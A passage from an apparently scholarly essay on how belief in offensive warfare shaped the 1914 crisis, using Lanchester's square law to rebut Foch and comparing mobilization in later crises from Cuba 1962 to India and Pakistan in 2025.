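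Wars since the 1860s should have made the planners more cautious. In the American Civil War, riflemen behind earthworks repeatedly repelled larger forces. Ottoman troops dug in at Plevna held up the Russian army for about five months in 1877. Boer riflemen threw back British frontal attacks in 1899, and the Japanese lost tens of thousands of men taking Port Arthur from the Russians in 1904–05. According to Van Evera, Europeans largely overlooked the evidence from these wars that the new weapons favored defenders.

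Some officers accepted that defence was stronger in a single battle but not in a whole war. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular writer, for example, thought the attacker would still win the campaign, because huge armies are hard to move and a defender would need too long to respond. But defenders could bring up reserves on their own railways, while attackers marched away from theirs as they advanced.

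### Foch's arithmetic

Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college and later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If better rifles let every man fire ten times a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more.

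Foch's subtraction is correct, but the difference in bullets does not decide who wins. The defenders in his second case also fire ten times as many bullets, so the attackers lose men ten times as fast. A model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914 makes this easy to check. Let *A* be the number of attackers and *D* the number of defenders. Each attacker hits *p* defenders a minute, and each defender hits *q* attackers a minute. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

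dA/dt = −qD

dD/dt = −pA

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that pA² − qD² stays constant throughout the fight. The attackers therefore win if pA² is larger than qD² at the start. This result is called Lanchester's square law because the numbers of men are squared.

If both sides shoot equally well, *p* and *q* are equal and cancel out. Subtracting the defenders' 1,000² = 1,000,000 from the attackers' 2,000² = 4,000,000 leaves 3,000,000, so √3,000,000, or about 1,732, of Foch's attackers remain when the last defender falls. If both sides fire ten times as fast, *p* and *q* are both multiplied by ten and still cancel out.

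| | One shot a minute | Ten shots a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' bullets per minute | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Defenders' bullets per minute | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Difference, which Foch counted | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ratio | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Attackers left at the end | 1,732 | 1,732 |
| Length of the fight, if one shot in 100 hits | 55 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

So the faster rifles only shorten the fight. The attackers win both times because Foch gave them twice as many men.

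He also left out cover. A man in a trench is much harder to hit than a man walking towards it. If the defenders are four times as hard to hit as the attackers, *p* is a quarter of *q*, and the two sides are evenly matched despite the attackers' greater numbers. If they are ten times as hard to hit, all 2,000 attackers fall and about 775 defenders survive. It would then take more than 3,160 attackers to overcome 1,000 defenders.

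A higher rate of fire does change the result in the defender's favor when the attackers have to cross open ground. Suppose the crossing takes ten minutes and the attackers cannot shoot effectively on the way. If each of the 1,000 defenders fires one shot a minute and one shot in 100 hits, they bring down 100 attackers. At ten shots a minute, they bring down 1,000. Foch's 2,000 attackers would lose half their men before firing and would no longer outnumber the defenders.

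Lanchester's law assumes that every soldier can see and shoot at every enemy, which seldom happened on a real battlefield. It also gives a sound reason to attack. Under the law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so the side that brings more men to one place has the advantage, and the attacker chooses the place. But this argument depends on surprise and movement, and faster-firing rifles do not strengthen it.

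### How belief in attack made war more likely

Offence-defence theory holds that wars become more likely when attacking is easier than usual. Its founding article is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that when one state arms to protect itself, it often makes its neighbours less safe. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), Fearon summarizes Jervis as claiming that competition between states grows fiercer when technology, geography or politics make attacks easier and more effective.

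Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, imagines two states whose ratio of forces swings from 2 to 1 in favour of one to 2 to 1 in favour of the other. If an attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage to conquer, the change matters little, because neither state can conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, the state that could have conquered its neighbour can now be conquered itself. Leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that attack is easy therefore worry about small changes in strength that they could otherwise ignore.

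In a 1984 article, Van Evera derives five dangers from this and finds each in the events of 1914. The first is a more aggressive foreign policy, because conquest looks easy and a state that feels unsafe wants more territory to protect itself. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. The same fear made other states resist more fiercely. Sazonov thought that if Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia, Bulgaria would be next and Germany would end up on the Black Sea. A French commentator calculated that for every Serbian soldier killed, Germany could send one more Prussian to the Moselle. Since each ally's army seemed vital to the others, Britain and France did little to hold Russia back.

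Leaders who favour attack also see a large reward for moving first. A surprise that changes the ratio of forces for a few days achieves little against strong defences, but it might win a war in which the first battles decide the outcome.

A third danger is that leaders act because of windows, periods when a state is stronger or weaker than it expects to be later. Russia's arms programme would enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years. Jagow wrote in July that once Russia was ready it would crush Germany by sheer numbers, and that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. During the war Bethmann Hollweg admitted that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. The belief in attack had helped create the window, because Germany had expanded its army after 1912 and provoked the Russian and French increases.

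The argument that states fought before their window closed fits Germany and Austria-Hungary better than their enemies. If time was on Russia's side, Russia should have wanted to wait. In *Better Now Than Later*, Jack Snyder (2014) asks why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. He treats this paradox as a limit on explanations that assume leaders were rational. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, reportedly said on 29 July that it would be a pity to avoid war, because France would never find better conditions. Moltke believed the same of Germany, and they could hardly both have been right.

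Fourth, governments turn to the fait accompli, acting without warning so that opponents learn of a step only after it has been taken. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to Bethmann Hollweg, summed up German policy as a fait accompli followed by friendliness towards the Entente. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July partly to prevent mediation. This gave Russia and Britain no time to warn Berlin how they would respond, so German leaders may have gone too far to back down safely before they realized it.

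The last danger is secrecy, because plans are more worth hiding when a surprise could decide the war. Germany kept its planned raid on Liège secret from Belgium and, to some extent, from its own chancellor. German diplomats then failed to tell other governments that German mobilization meant war. Grey thought Russian mobilization was a reasonable precaution, and he kept working on peace proposals that could have succeeded only if the armies had been able to mobilize and then wait.

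In 1998 Van Evera lengthened this list to ten, adding effects such as faster arms races and failed negotiations. A theory with so many effects is hard to disprove because it can explain almost any hostile act by a frightened government. Fearon also points out that easy conquest ought to make leaders more careful, since a state that starts a war then runs a greater risk of losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that hardly any policymakers have argued this way. The tsar and the Kaiser both hesitated in the last days of the crisis, which suggests that fear of losing a war restrained them a little, though neither gave the power of the attack as his reason for caution.

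### What a day's delay seemed to cost

Whether the war was preemptive depends on how much the governments thought they could gain by moving first. Van Evera says the gain depends on how secretly a state can mobilize or attack, how much its secret move would change the ratio of forces, and how much valuable territory it could then conquer or hold. A state has no reason to go first if it cannot act in secret, if acting early would not change the ratio, or if the new ratio would not win or save any territory.

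Commanders talked as if days mattered. At the end of July Joffre told the French cabinet that once Germany had started its preparations, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up its reservists. Yanushkevich told Sazonov that Russia might lose the war before it could draw its sword. Moltke warned the Austrians on 30 July that every hour made things worse. On 1 August Bethmann Hollweg said that falling behind Russia would put East and West Prussia at Russia's mercy, and perhaps Posen and Silesia too. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish earlier.

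Many leaders also believed that an army could mobilize in secret for a while. Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia during the Balkan crisis of 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing, and the Russian command did not want to be caught out again. Sazonov seems to have hoped that Russia could mobilize without Germany noticing. He was astonished when the German ambassador arrived on the morning of 31 July with one of the red posters calling up Russia's reservists.

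Van Evera examines five early military moves, and governments tried to hide four of them: Russia's preparatory measures of 25–26 July, its general mobilization of 30 July, France's first precautions, and Germany's plan to seize Liège. The fifth, Russia's partial mobilization, was public from the start.

The secrecy gained them little time. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11:45 the next morning, and Germany began its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m., less than twenty hours after the Russian order. At Joffre's rate, a twenty-hour lag would have meant losing eight to ten miles of territory. Van Evera puts the longest lead any state could have gained at two to four days.

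On 30 July the French cabinet ordered its troops to stay about ten kilometres behind the frontier, so that nobody could accuse France of provoking a clash. This gave up about half the ground that Joffre later said France would lose by a day's delay. Van Evera himself concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". This seems right for Russia and France, whose leaders gave fear of falling behind as a reason for mobilizing. Germany waited until it had confirmed Russia's mobilization order, partly because its leaders wanted Russia to take the blame.

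The belief in attack also helps explain why the war plans were so hard to change. A staff prepares the options it would be willing to use. If it believes an enemy can exploit any weak frontier within days, mobilizing against one neighbour while leaving another front open will seem reckless, and it will see little point in working out the timetables. It will also be more afraid to improvise, because even a brief muddle on the railways might let the enemy in. Van Evera suggests that the Russian staff may even have left partial mobilization unplanned so that ministers could not choose it. His evidence is indirect and consists of the officers' general opinions and signs that they exaggerated the technical difficulty. Moltke's reasons for dropping the eastern plan are better documented.

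### Why soldiers preferred the attack

Snyder looked to the interests of armies to explain why such a harmful belief was so widespread. His 1984 paper, *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, starts from the same puzzle as Van Evera: the new defensive weapons should have made Europe very stable, yet every state had reason to fear invasion. In his book *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1989 edition), he argues that an army's doctrine may follow its needs as an organization more closely than it follows the weapons of the day.

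Attacking gives an army certainty, since it can write a timetable in advance and make the enemy respond, while a defender has to wait and adapt. It also protects the generals' autonomy, because a short, decisive campaign leaves them in charge, while a long defensive war brings in finance ministers and diplomats. Attacking also brings prestige and money, because an army that promises victory can ask for more men than one that promises a stalemate.

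Barry Posen made a similar argument about armies in general in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* follow the same reasoning. Armies go for years without any reliable test of their methods, and then a single failure can destroy them. An agreed doctrine is therefore so valuable to them that they may prefer a poor one to none. Striking first lets an army carry out its own procedures and stops the enemy from doing the same. Officers also have only one possible employer, so they have a strong interest in the army's size, wealth and independence. The secrecy that protects their plans from foreign enemies also helps keep politicians out.

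These motives exist in most armies at most times, so they cannot by themselves explain why offensive doctrines were so extreme in 1914. The French army of the 1930s had the same motives but prepared to defend behind the Maginot Line. Posen argues that governments can overrule their soldiers when they feel threatened enough. In the later 1930s, British ministers made the air force spend more on defensive fighters, although its commanders preferred bombers. To explain the extremes of 1914, Snyder looks at what was unusual about the relations between soldiers and civilians in each country before the war.

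In Germany, hardly anyone outside the General Staff could challenge its war plans. Its chief reported directly to the Kaiser, and its reputation came from the quick victories of 1866 and 1870. The elder Moltke, who won both, later planned to defend in the west and make only a limited attack in the east. Such a war would probably have ended in negotiations. Schlieffen wanted a decisive victory instead, and Snyder argues that German planners came to believe it was possible because they thought it was necessary. Schlieffen's own memorandum supports this reading, because in it he admitted that the army was too weak for his plan and included corps that did not yet exist.

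Schlieffen's share of this blame is disputed. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* contrasts Snyder's account with that of the historian Terence Holmes, who argues that Schlieffen meant the all-out offensive for a war against France alone and ruled out a strategic offensive if Germany had to fight on two fronts without clear superiority. If Holmes is right, the younger Moltke applied the plan to a war it did not suit. Snyder's explanation would fit Moltke's choice just as well, because by then the General Staff was even more committed to a quick victory.

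In France, officers used the doctrine of attack to protect the army from its own government. Left-wing governments distrusted the officer corps after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted a Jewish officer of treason on false evidence. They cut military service to two years in 1905 and wanted to rely more on reservists. Officers answered that reservists might hold a trench, but only long-serving regulars could attack. An army that planned to attack therefore had to keep its regulars, as the officers wanted. A chapter title in *The Ideology of the Offensive* describes the doctrine as an "institutional defense".

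General Victor Michel, who would have commanded the French army in a war, challenged this commitment in 1911. He expected the Germans to come through Belgium and proposed to meet them with a defensive line that used large numbers of reservists alongside the regulars. His fellow generals rejected the plan, and he lost his post to Joffre. Michel had predicted the German attack more accurately than they had. In 1913 parliament restored three years of military service.

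Russia's planners disagreed about where to attack. Danilov's 1910 plan pulled the assembly areas back from exposed Russian Poland and put most of the army opposite Germany. Staff officers in the Kiev district wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Nobody had both the authority and the will to choose, so the 1912 plan provided for both offensives, with too few troops to be sure that either would succeed. In August 1914 two Russian armies entered East Prussia before their supply services were ready, and by the end of the month the Germans had destroyed one of them at Tannenberg.

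### Did the alliances require attacks?

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that this account left out the strongest reason for offensive plans, which was that the powers needed them to protect their allies. France and Russia lay on opposite sides of Germany. If both had waited behind their frontiers, Germany could have left a small force facing one and defeated the other. Nor could Russia have helped Serbia by staying behind its own frontier. Sagan therefore thought that purely defensive armies would also have been dangerous, because an aggressor could have conquered weaker states while their protectors stayed at home.

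The war gives Sagan some support. Russia's invasion of East Prussia led Moltke to move two corps out of Belgium just as France needed relief, and Conrad kept his promise to Germany by attacking in Galicia. In his 1998 article, Van Evera also concedes the general point that a state can need offensive forces to defend its allies.

Snyder replied to Sagan in the same journal that alliances could not explain the offensives the staffs actually chose. His best example is the German plan. If Germany's first concern had been to save Austria-Hungary, it should have defended its short, fortified western border and sent its spare armies east. Instead it sent almost its whole army west and left its ally to face most of the Russian army for weeks. France also didn't have to attack to help Russia once the main German force had come west, because holding out would have kept that force busy. Joffre attacked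 anyway, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone.

Sagan's explanation is strongest for Russia, which had made France a specific promise that it could only keep by invading Germany. But the alliance does not explain why Russia attacked Austria-Hungary at full strength at the same time. Alliances gave the staffs a good reason to plan an attack, and organizational interests help explain why they planned to attack on such a large scale and began so early.

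### Did the armies ignore the new weapons?

The military historian Antulio Echevarria disputes Van Evera and Snyder's assumption that soldiers overlooked what modern weapons could do. In *Tomorrow's Army* (1998), he found that after-action reports, official histories and professional journals before 1914 discussed the new firepower at length. Officers knew that rifles, machine guns and quick-firing guns had created a "deadly zone" of 1,000 metres or more in front of a defender. Many predicted that battles would look like sieges. Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker famous for forecasting a stalemate, differed from the professionals mainly in concluding that war would therefore cease. StrategyPage, reviewing Echevarria's book *After Clausewitz*, notes that German writers even took the American Civil War as their model for cavalry fighting on foot.

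The officers saw crossing the deadly zone as the main problem of tactics. British, French, German and American drill regulations recommended small, spread-out groups advancing in short rushes from cover to cover. The attackers would then concentrate all their guns and rifles on one point until the defenders there could no longer shoot back, and then charge. The plan depended on gaining fire superiority, which in Lanchester's terms means making *p* larger than *q* at the point of attack, regardless of cover. Echevarria judges this a logical idea that turned out to be wrong. The armies had no good way to break through a defence several lines deep, or to keep moving once they had made a gap.

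Echevarria's later article, *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002), also gives a more sympathetic account of the talk about courage. It argues that military writers stressed the offensive spirit because soldiers would need unusual resolve to use modern weapons under fire, and that these writers did not expect morale alone to defeat machine guns. But Joffre's pronouncements suggest that some senior officers were less careful than the regulations.

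Recent wars gave armies reasons to hope that attacks could succeed. The Japanese had lost heavily against the Russians, but many of their attacks succeeded when they had enough support from heavy artillery and machine guns, and Japan won the war. Observers could blame the failed attacks on terrain, training or poor leadership. Armies could not test whether attacks would work in peacetime, because a realistic exercise would have killed the men taking part. According to Echevarria, even the first eight weeks of fighting in the west in 1914 seemed to confirm that a well-supported attack could succeed, and in the east that impression lasted longer.

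Echevarria's evidence suggests that "cult" is too strong a word for much of what officers thought. It weakens Van Evera's account of the crisis less, because the five dangers require only that leaders expected attacks to work. A French minister who heard in July 1914 that each day's delay would lose ten miles of territory had the same reason to hurry whether the general advising him was a fanatic or had carefully studied the reports from Manchuria.

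## Have rigid plans driven other crises?

In 1914 the four continental great powers were all at war within a week of the first order for general mobilization. There have been very few similar cases since 1815, though there should be many if mobilization usually had this effect or if fear that the enemy would strike first often started wars. In several crises, armies mobilized or governments depended on plans as inflexible as Germany's, and no war followed.

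### How often fear starts a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the 67 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1980. He called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Only three wars, less than 5 per cent, met this definition: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Reiter's main explanation for their rarity is that a state that attacks first may lose allies and foreign sympathy, and leaders often think this political harm outweighs the military gain.

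Even a count of three preemptive wars may be too high. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, thinks China's fear that American troops would continue past the Korean border was almost certainly mistaken, though a mistaken fear still counts under Reiter's definition. A 2006 RAND Corporation study, also called *Striking First*, calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century. It finds both preventive and preemptive motives in 1914.

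Researchers who also count preventive wars reach much higher figures. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent of them, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. The share could be as low as 19 per cent or as high as 33, depending on the coding rules. He counted a war if a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. On average, the attackers had less than half the power of their targets, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation. But his databases do not record how soon an attacker expected to be attacked, so they cannot distinguish fear of an imminent attack from a longer-term fear. His figure is therefore compatible with Reiter's.

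Some writers use "preemptive" much more broadly. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, for example, describes the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany as a preemptive race. Reiter's narrower count is more useful for judging the 1914 argument, which concerns fears of an attack within days or weeks.

A list of wars leaves out every crisis in which armies mobilized and then went home. The databases Lindley used also record about 2,300 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another, or about 29 for every major war. This ratio is a poor guide to what usually follows a mobilization, because most of the disputes involved much less than calling up an army, and a single war can include several of them. The individual crises are better evidence.

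### Austria-Hungary and Russia, 1912–13

In October 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies attacked the Ottoman Empire, and by late November Serbian troops had reached the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary was determined not to let Serbia keep a port there. Russia supported Serbia's claim but did not want to fight for it.

Both empires strengthened their armies without mobilizing them. Russia kept a class of conscripts in uniform after their service should have ended, which gave it several hundred thousand extra trained men over the winter. Austria-Hungary called up reservists to bring its units in Galicia and Bosnia closer to war strength. Conrad, who returned as chief of staff in December, wanted to use them against Serbia, but Emperor Franz Joseph refused. A few weeks earlier, the tsar had backed a partial mobilization until his civilian ministers talked him out of it.

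Meanwhile the great powers' ambassadors met in London and agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia away from the sea. In February 1913 Franz Joseph sent a personal envoy, Prince Gottfried zu Hohenlohe, to St Petersburg. On 11 March the two governments announced that Russia would release its extra conscripts and Austria-Hungary would reduce its forces in Galicia.

The two armies were able to face each other for about four months because neither had begun to carry out its war plan. The Russian conscripts stayed in their barracks, the railways kept to their civilian timetables, and no commander had to seize a fortress before the enemy could man it. Each government could send its additional troops home or keep them for another month, with only the expense of paying and feeding them.

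The peaceful outcome had other causes besides flexible measures. In February Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke both advised Vienna to hold back, whereas in July 1914 Germany promised its support. Neither emperor wanted war over a Serbian port. If Franz Joseph had agreed with Conrad, the reservists in Bosnia would have made it easier to attack Serbia.

The experience also made Austrian leaders less patient. Keeping so many reservists under arms had cost a great deal, and Serbia still came out of the Balkan Wars with nearly twice its former territory. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary instead gave Serbia eight days to withdraw its troops from Albania, and Serbia complied. Austrian leaders then had some reason to prefer an ultimatum to keeping reservists mobilized through another winter.

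### Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy later estimated the chance of disaster at between one in three and one in two.

The Cuban Missile Crisis became the best-known test of the idea that governments act through routines, largely because of Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969). Allison argued that most analysts explain foreign policy as if each government were one person choosing the best means to an end, an approach he called Model I. Under Model II, a government's actions are the outputs of large organizations following routines. Under Model III, they result from bargaining among officials who want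 different things.

Allison illustrated the three models with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen would assume that a single player is trying to win. After several games, the viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of organizations is playing, each moving its own pieces by a standard procedure. The viewer might also suspect that several players with different aims are bargaining over each move, which could leave a rook guarding its own corner of the board while its side loses a knight.

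Several events in the crisis fit Model II. *The Fog of Organizations* (Munson, 2013), a review of Allison's later book with Philip Zelikow, describes how the Soviet missile crews revealed their sites. Leaders in Moscow wanted the sites hidden, but the crews followed their manuals, which did not cover camouflage because nobody camouflaged such sites inside the Soviet Union. The crews also laid out the warhead bunkers in the standard pattern, which American analysts recognized in photographs. An observer using Model I could easily have concluded that Moscow wanted the Americans to see the missiles.

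American organizations also kept to their procedures. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, questioned Admiral George Anderson about the blockade, Anderson told him to trust the Navy and pointed to a large binder containing the existing plan. Kennedy told the State Department to discuss with Turkey the possible withdrawal of the American Jupiter missiles there. Its diplomats had long wanted to replace national missile forces with a shared NATO force, which would take years. Munson recounts that they never raised an immediate withdrawal with the Turks. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes two more routines that continued without anyone thinking through the risk. The Air Force test-fired a long-range missile from California on 26 October because the test was scheduled, and the next day a U-2 spy plane on a regular air-sampling flight strayed over Soviet territory.

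Betts points out that American nuclear bombers were then on hair-trigger alert, so any of these accidents could have had terrible results. But none of them started a war, and the Navy's binder may have helped prevent one. Kennedy wanted a response short of an air strike, and the Navy could begin a blockade two days after his speech because it had already planned one. In 1914, Sazonov wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, but he had no existing plan for doing so.

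In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) argued that Allison's approach understates the president's power. A president chooses the heads of the large departments, decides who can speak to him, and can dismiss those who resist. When a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 on 27 October, Kennedy's crisis committee decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site in response, but Kennedy overruled it. He also dealt with the Jupiters himself, through a private promise that his brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador.

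Krasner also challenged the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit. McNamara ran the armed forces but argued for more caution than the generals, while Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had no departmental interest to defend in a missile crisis. If policy came only from standard procedures, it would change little from year to year, yet Richard Nixon had just visited China after two decades of hostility. In Krasner's view, organizations act independently mainly when the president is not paying attention. He worried that leaders would use the theory to escape blame by claiming that nobody could control the bureaucracy.

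Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond made a more technical criticism in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), arguing that simple routines need not produce simple or predictable behaviour. An organization can combine many routines into a complicated response, and its departments can work on different parts of a problem at the same time, which one person cannot do. A large stock of routines may therefore make a government more adaptable. The German army's second list of unloading stations in Lorraine is a small example, since it let the staff change the deployment by switching to another prepared procedure.

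These criticisms are weaker against the part of Allison's argument that matters most for 1914. Krasner accepts that new procedures take time to develop, and that an organization presents an option more convincingly if it has worked on it in advance. An attentive president can veto an air strike immediately, but has to wait for a blockade plan if nobody has written one. Allison also offered his three accounts of the blockade as ways of generating hypotheses, not as proof of any of the models.

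Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of the first month of the war in 1914. His brother recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that the president did not want anyone to write a similar book about October 1962.

### The first American nuclear war plan

The year before the Cuban crisis, Kennedy faced a confrontation over Berlin, and his nuclear plan left him almost no choice about how to fight. In the 1950s the Air Force and the Navy had each drawn up its own list of nuclear targets, and their attacks would have overlapped and endangered each other's crews. In 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower had them combine the lists. The result was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, which took effect in April 1961.

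With enough time to prepare, the United States would have launched more than 3,000 nuclear weapons at the Soviet Union, China and their allies in one coordinated attack. China was a target even if it took no part in the war. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese in what might not be their war. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the military expected 275 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China within hours.

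General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Kennedy on the plan on 13 September 1961. He said the planners had designed it to be carried out as a whole and that using only part of it would bring grave risks. Some of these risks arose because the attacks depended on one another. Early strikes were supposed to destroy air defences so that later bombers could get through, and planners had timed the explosions so that crews would not fly into one another's blasts. Lemnitzer also feared that the Soviet Union would use any weapons not targeted in a partial attack against the United States.

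The Russian generals had raised the same kind of objection to partial mobilization in 1914, arguing that it would spoil full mobilization. Lemnitzer made both a technical claim and a strategic one, as Moltke had on 1 August. Better computers or more planners could have helped with the timing of the bombers but could not have removed the danger of retaliation.

Civilian officials wanted alternatives. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had outlined a much smaller attack on Soviet nuclear forces that September. McNamara ordered a revision of the whole plan. Its replacement, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and divided the targets into groups so that a president could, for example, hold back attacks on cities. But even the smaller options were enormous. Nixon complained about this when he took office in 1969, but he did not sign a directive calling for properly limited options until January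 1974. The military put a plan based on it into effect in 1976.

Moving from one massive attack to a plan with small options took fifteen years and pressure from several administrations. The change was slow partly because the targeting work was difficult and partly because some officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited. Krasner was right that leaders can change a plan if they care enough about it. But no president could have made that change during the Berlin crisis, just as the Kaiser could not create an eastern deployment on the evening of 1 August.

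SIOP-62 was at least as rigid as the German plan, yet it did not push the United States into war over Berlin, because American forces could get ready without starting to fight. Bomber crews could stand by their aircraft for months, as they already did in peacetime. Unlike the German plan, SIOP-62 did not require troops to capture a fortress on the third day. The worst pressure would have come if radar operators had reported incoming missiles, because the president would then have had only minutes to decide whether to launch.

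### Egypt and Israel, 1967

The Israeli government mobilized in May 1967 and waited more than two weeks before it attacked. The crisis began on 14 May, when President Gamal Abdel Nasser moved Egyptian troops into the Sinai peninsula after a false Soviet report that Israel was about to attack Syria. He asked the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and on the night of 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping.

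Israel had a small standing army and depended on reservists. It also had a plan, called Moked, to destroy the Egyptian air force on the ground by sending nearly all its own combat aircraft in the opening strike. Pilots had practised the attack for years. The plan would work only if the Egyptians were not expecting it.

The prime minister, Levi Eshkol, first tried diplomacy. His foreign minister visited Paris, London and Washington, and President Lyndon Johnson asked Israel not to act alone. On the night of 27 May, ministers split nine to nine on going to war, and Eshkol agreed to wait. The generals argued that each day gave the Egyptians more time to dig in. By 4 June the government had a new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and a clear majority for war. The next morning, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force in about three hours.

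Betts thinks this is the one clear case in which a preemptive attack was right, because Israel could not stay on the defensive. Within its 1967 borders, an Arab offensive could have cut the country apart. Israel also had to mobilize its reserves fully to match Arab numbers, but it could not keep them mobilized for long without risking economic collapse, because the soldiers were its workers. Israel could therefore mobilize and then wait, but waiting became more expensive every week.

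Whether Nasser was about to attack is disputed. His army had prepared an air and ground offensive for late May (Michael Oren, *Six Days of War*, 2002), but he called it off after warnings from Washington and Moscow. He seems to have hoped for a political victory and accepted that Israel might strike first. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove an attack was coming and that Israel had decided to attack Nasser.

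If Begin was right, Israel seems to have gone to war more to restore its position while a surprise could still work than to respond to an imminent blow. Either way, the advantage of moving first was far greater than in 1914, when the first country to mobilize could hope for a lead of two to four days. A few hours of surprise gave Israel control of the air for the rest of the war.

### India and Pakistan, 2001–02

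On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in New Delhi. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and within days ordered its largest mobilization since 1971. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government wanted Pakistan to stop supporting these groups and considered punishing Pakistan by force if it refused.

The Indian army's plan was slow to carry out. Defensive corps held positions near the border, but the three large strike corps meant to drive deep into Pakistan were based in the interior and needed about three weeks to reach the frontier. By then Pakistan had deployed its own army, and the United States, which needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan, was pressing both sides to hold back. On 12 January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, condemned terrorism in a speech and banned several militant groups, and India did not attack.

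Roughly half a million Indian soldiers stayed in position. In May gunmen killed soldiers and members of their families at an army camp in Kashmir, and India again came close to war. American diplomats got Musharraf to promise to end infiltration into Indian Kashmir, and in October 2002 India announced that the troops would go home. Hundreds of Indian soldiers had died, many in accidents while laying or clearing mines.

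The slow mobilization gave diplomats several weeks to work, but other things also kept the peace. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and American forces in Pakistan complicated any invasion. India held back again in May, when its strike corps were already at the border, so lack of readiness cannot explain its restraint the second time.

Many Indian officers saw the delay as a failure. In 2004 the army announced a new approach called Cold Start, which Walter Ladwig analyses in *A Cold Start for Hot Wars?* (2008). The army would divide the strike corps into about eight smaller battle groups, based closer to the border and able to attack within three or four days. They would make advances that India hoped would be too shallow to provoke a nuclear response. One purpose was to act before foreign governments could intervene. Ladwig reports that some supporters also wanted to leave India's own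 politicians less time to lose their nerve.

A faster army would give an Indian government an option it lacked in 2001, but it would also remove the three-week delay during which Musharraf made his speech. Pakistan responded by developing Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile for use against invading troops, and first tested it in 2011. Indian troops who advanced quickly might now face nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and Pakistani commanders would have less time to decide whether to use them.

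In May 2025 India used force against Pakistan without its slow strike corps. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April, the government took about two weeks to prepare its response, then hit targets in Pakistan with missiles and aircraft. Pakistan retaliated, and the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone attacks for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May. American diplomats had worked for months in 2002 while the armies waited, but in 2025 they had to negotiate while the two sides were firing.

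### Why some crises stopped

| Crisis | How long could the forces wait? | What did striking first promise? | What did the leaders want? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balkans, 1912–13 | Months, at some expense | Little | Both emperors wanted to avoid war | Both sides reduced their forces |
| July 1914 | Germany, about three days; others longer | A lead of a few days | Vienna wanted war with Serbia, and Berlin accepted the risk of a wider one | General war |
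| Berlin, 1961 | Months or longer | Fewer Soviet weapons left to retaliate | Both sides wanted to avoid war | No war |
| Cuba, 1962 | Weeks at high alert | A chance to destroy the missiles before they were ready | Both leaders wanted a way out | The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles |
| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | Israel, a few weeks | Control of the air | Israel wanted the threat removed, and Nasser wanted a political victory | War |
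| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | About ten months | Little once Pakistan had deployed | India wanted Pakistan to act against militants | India withdrew its troops |

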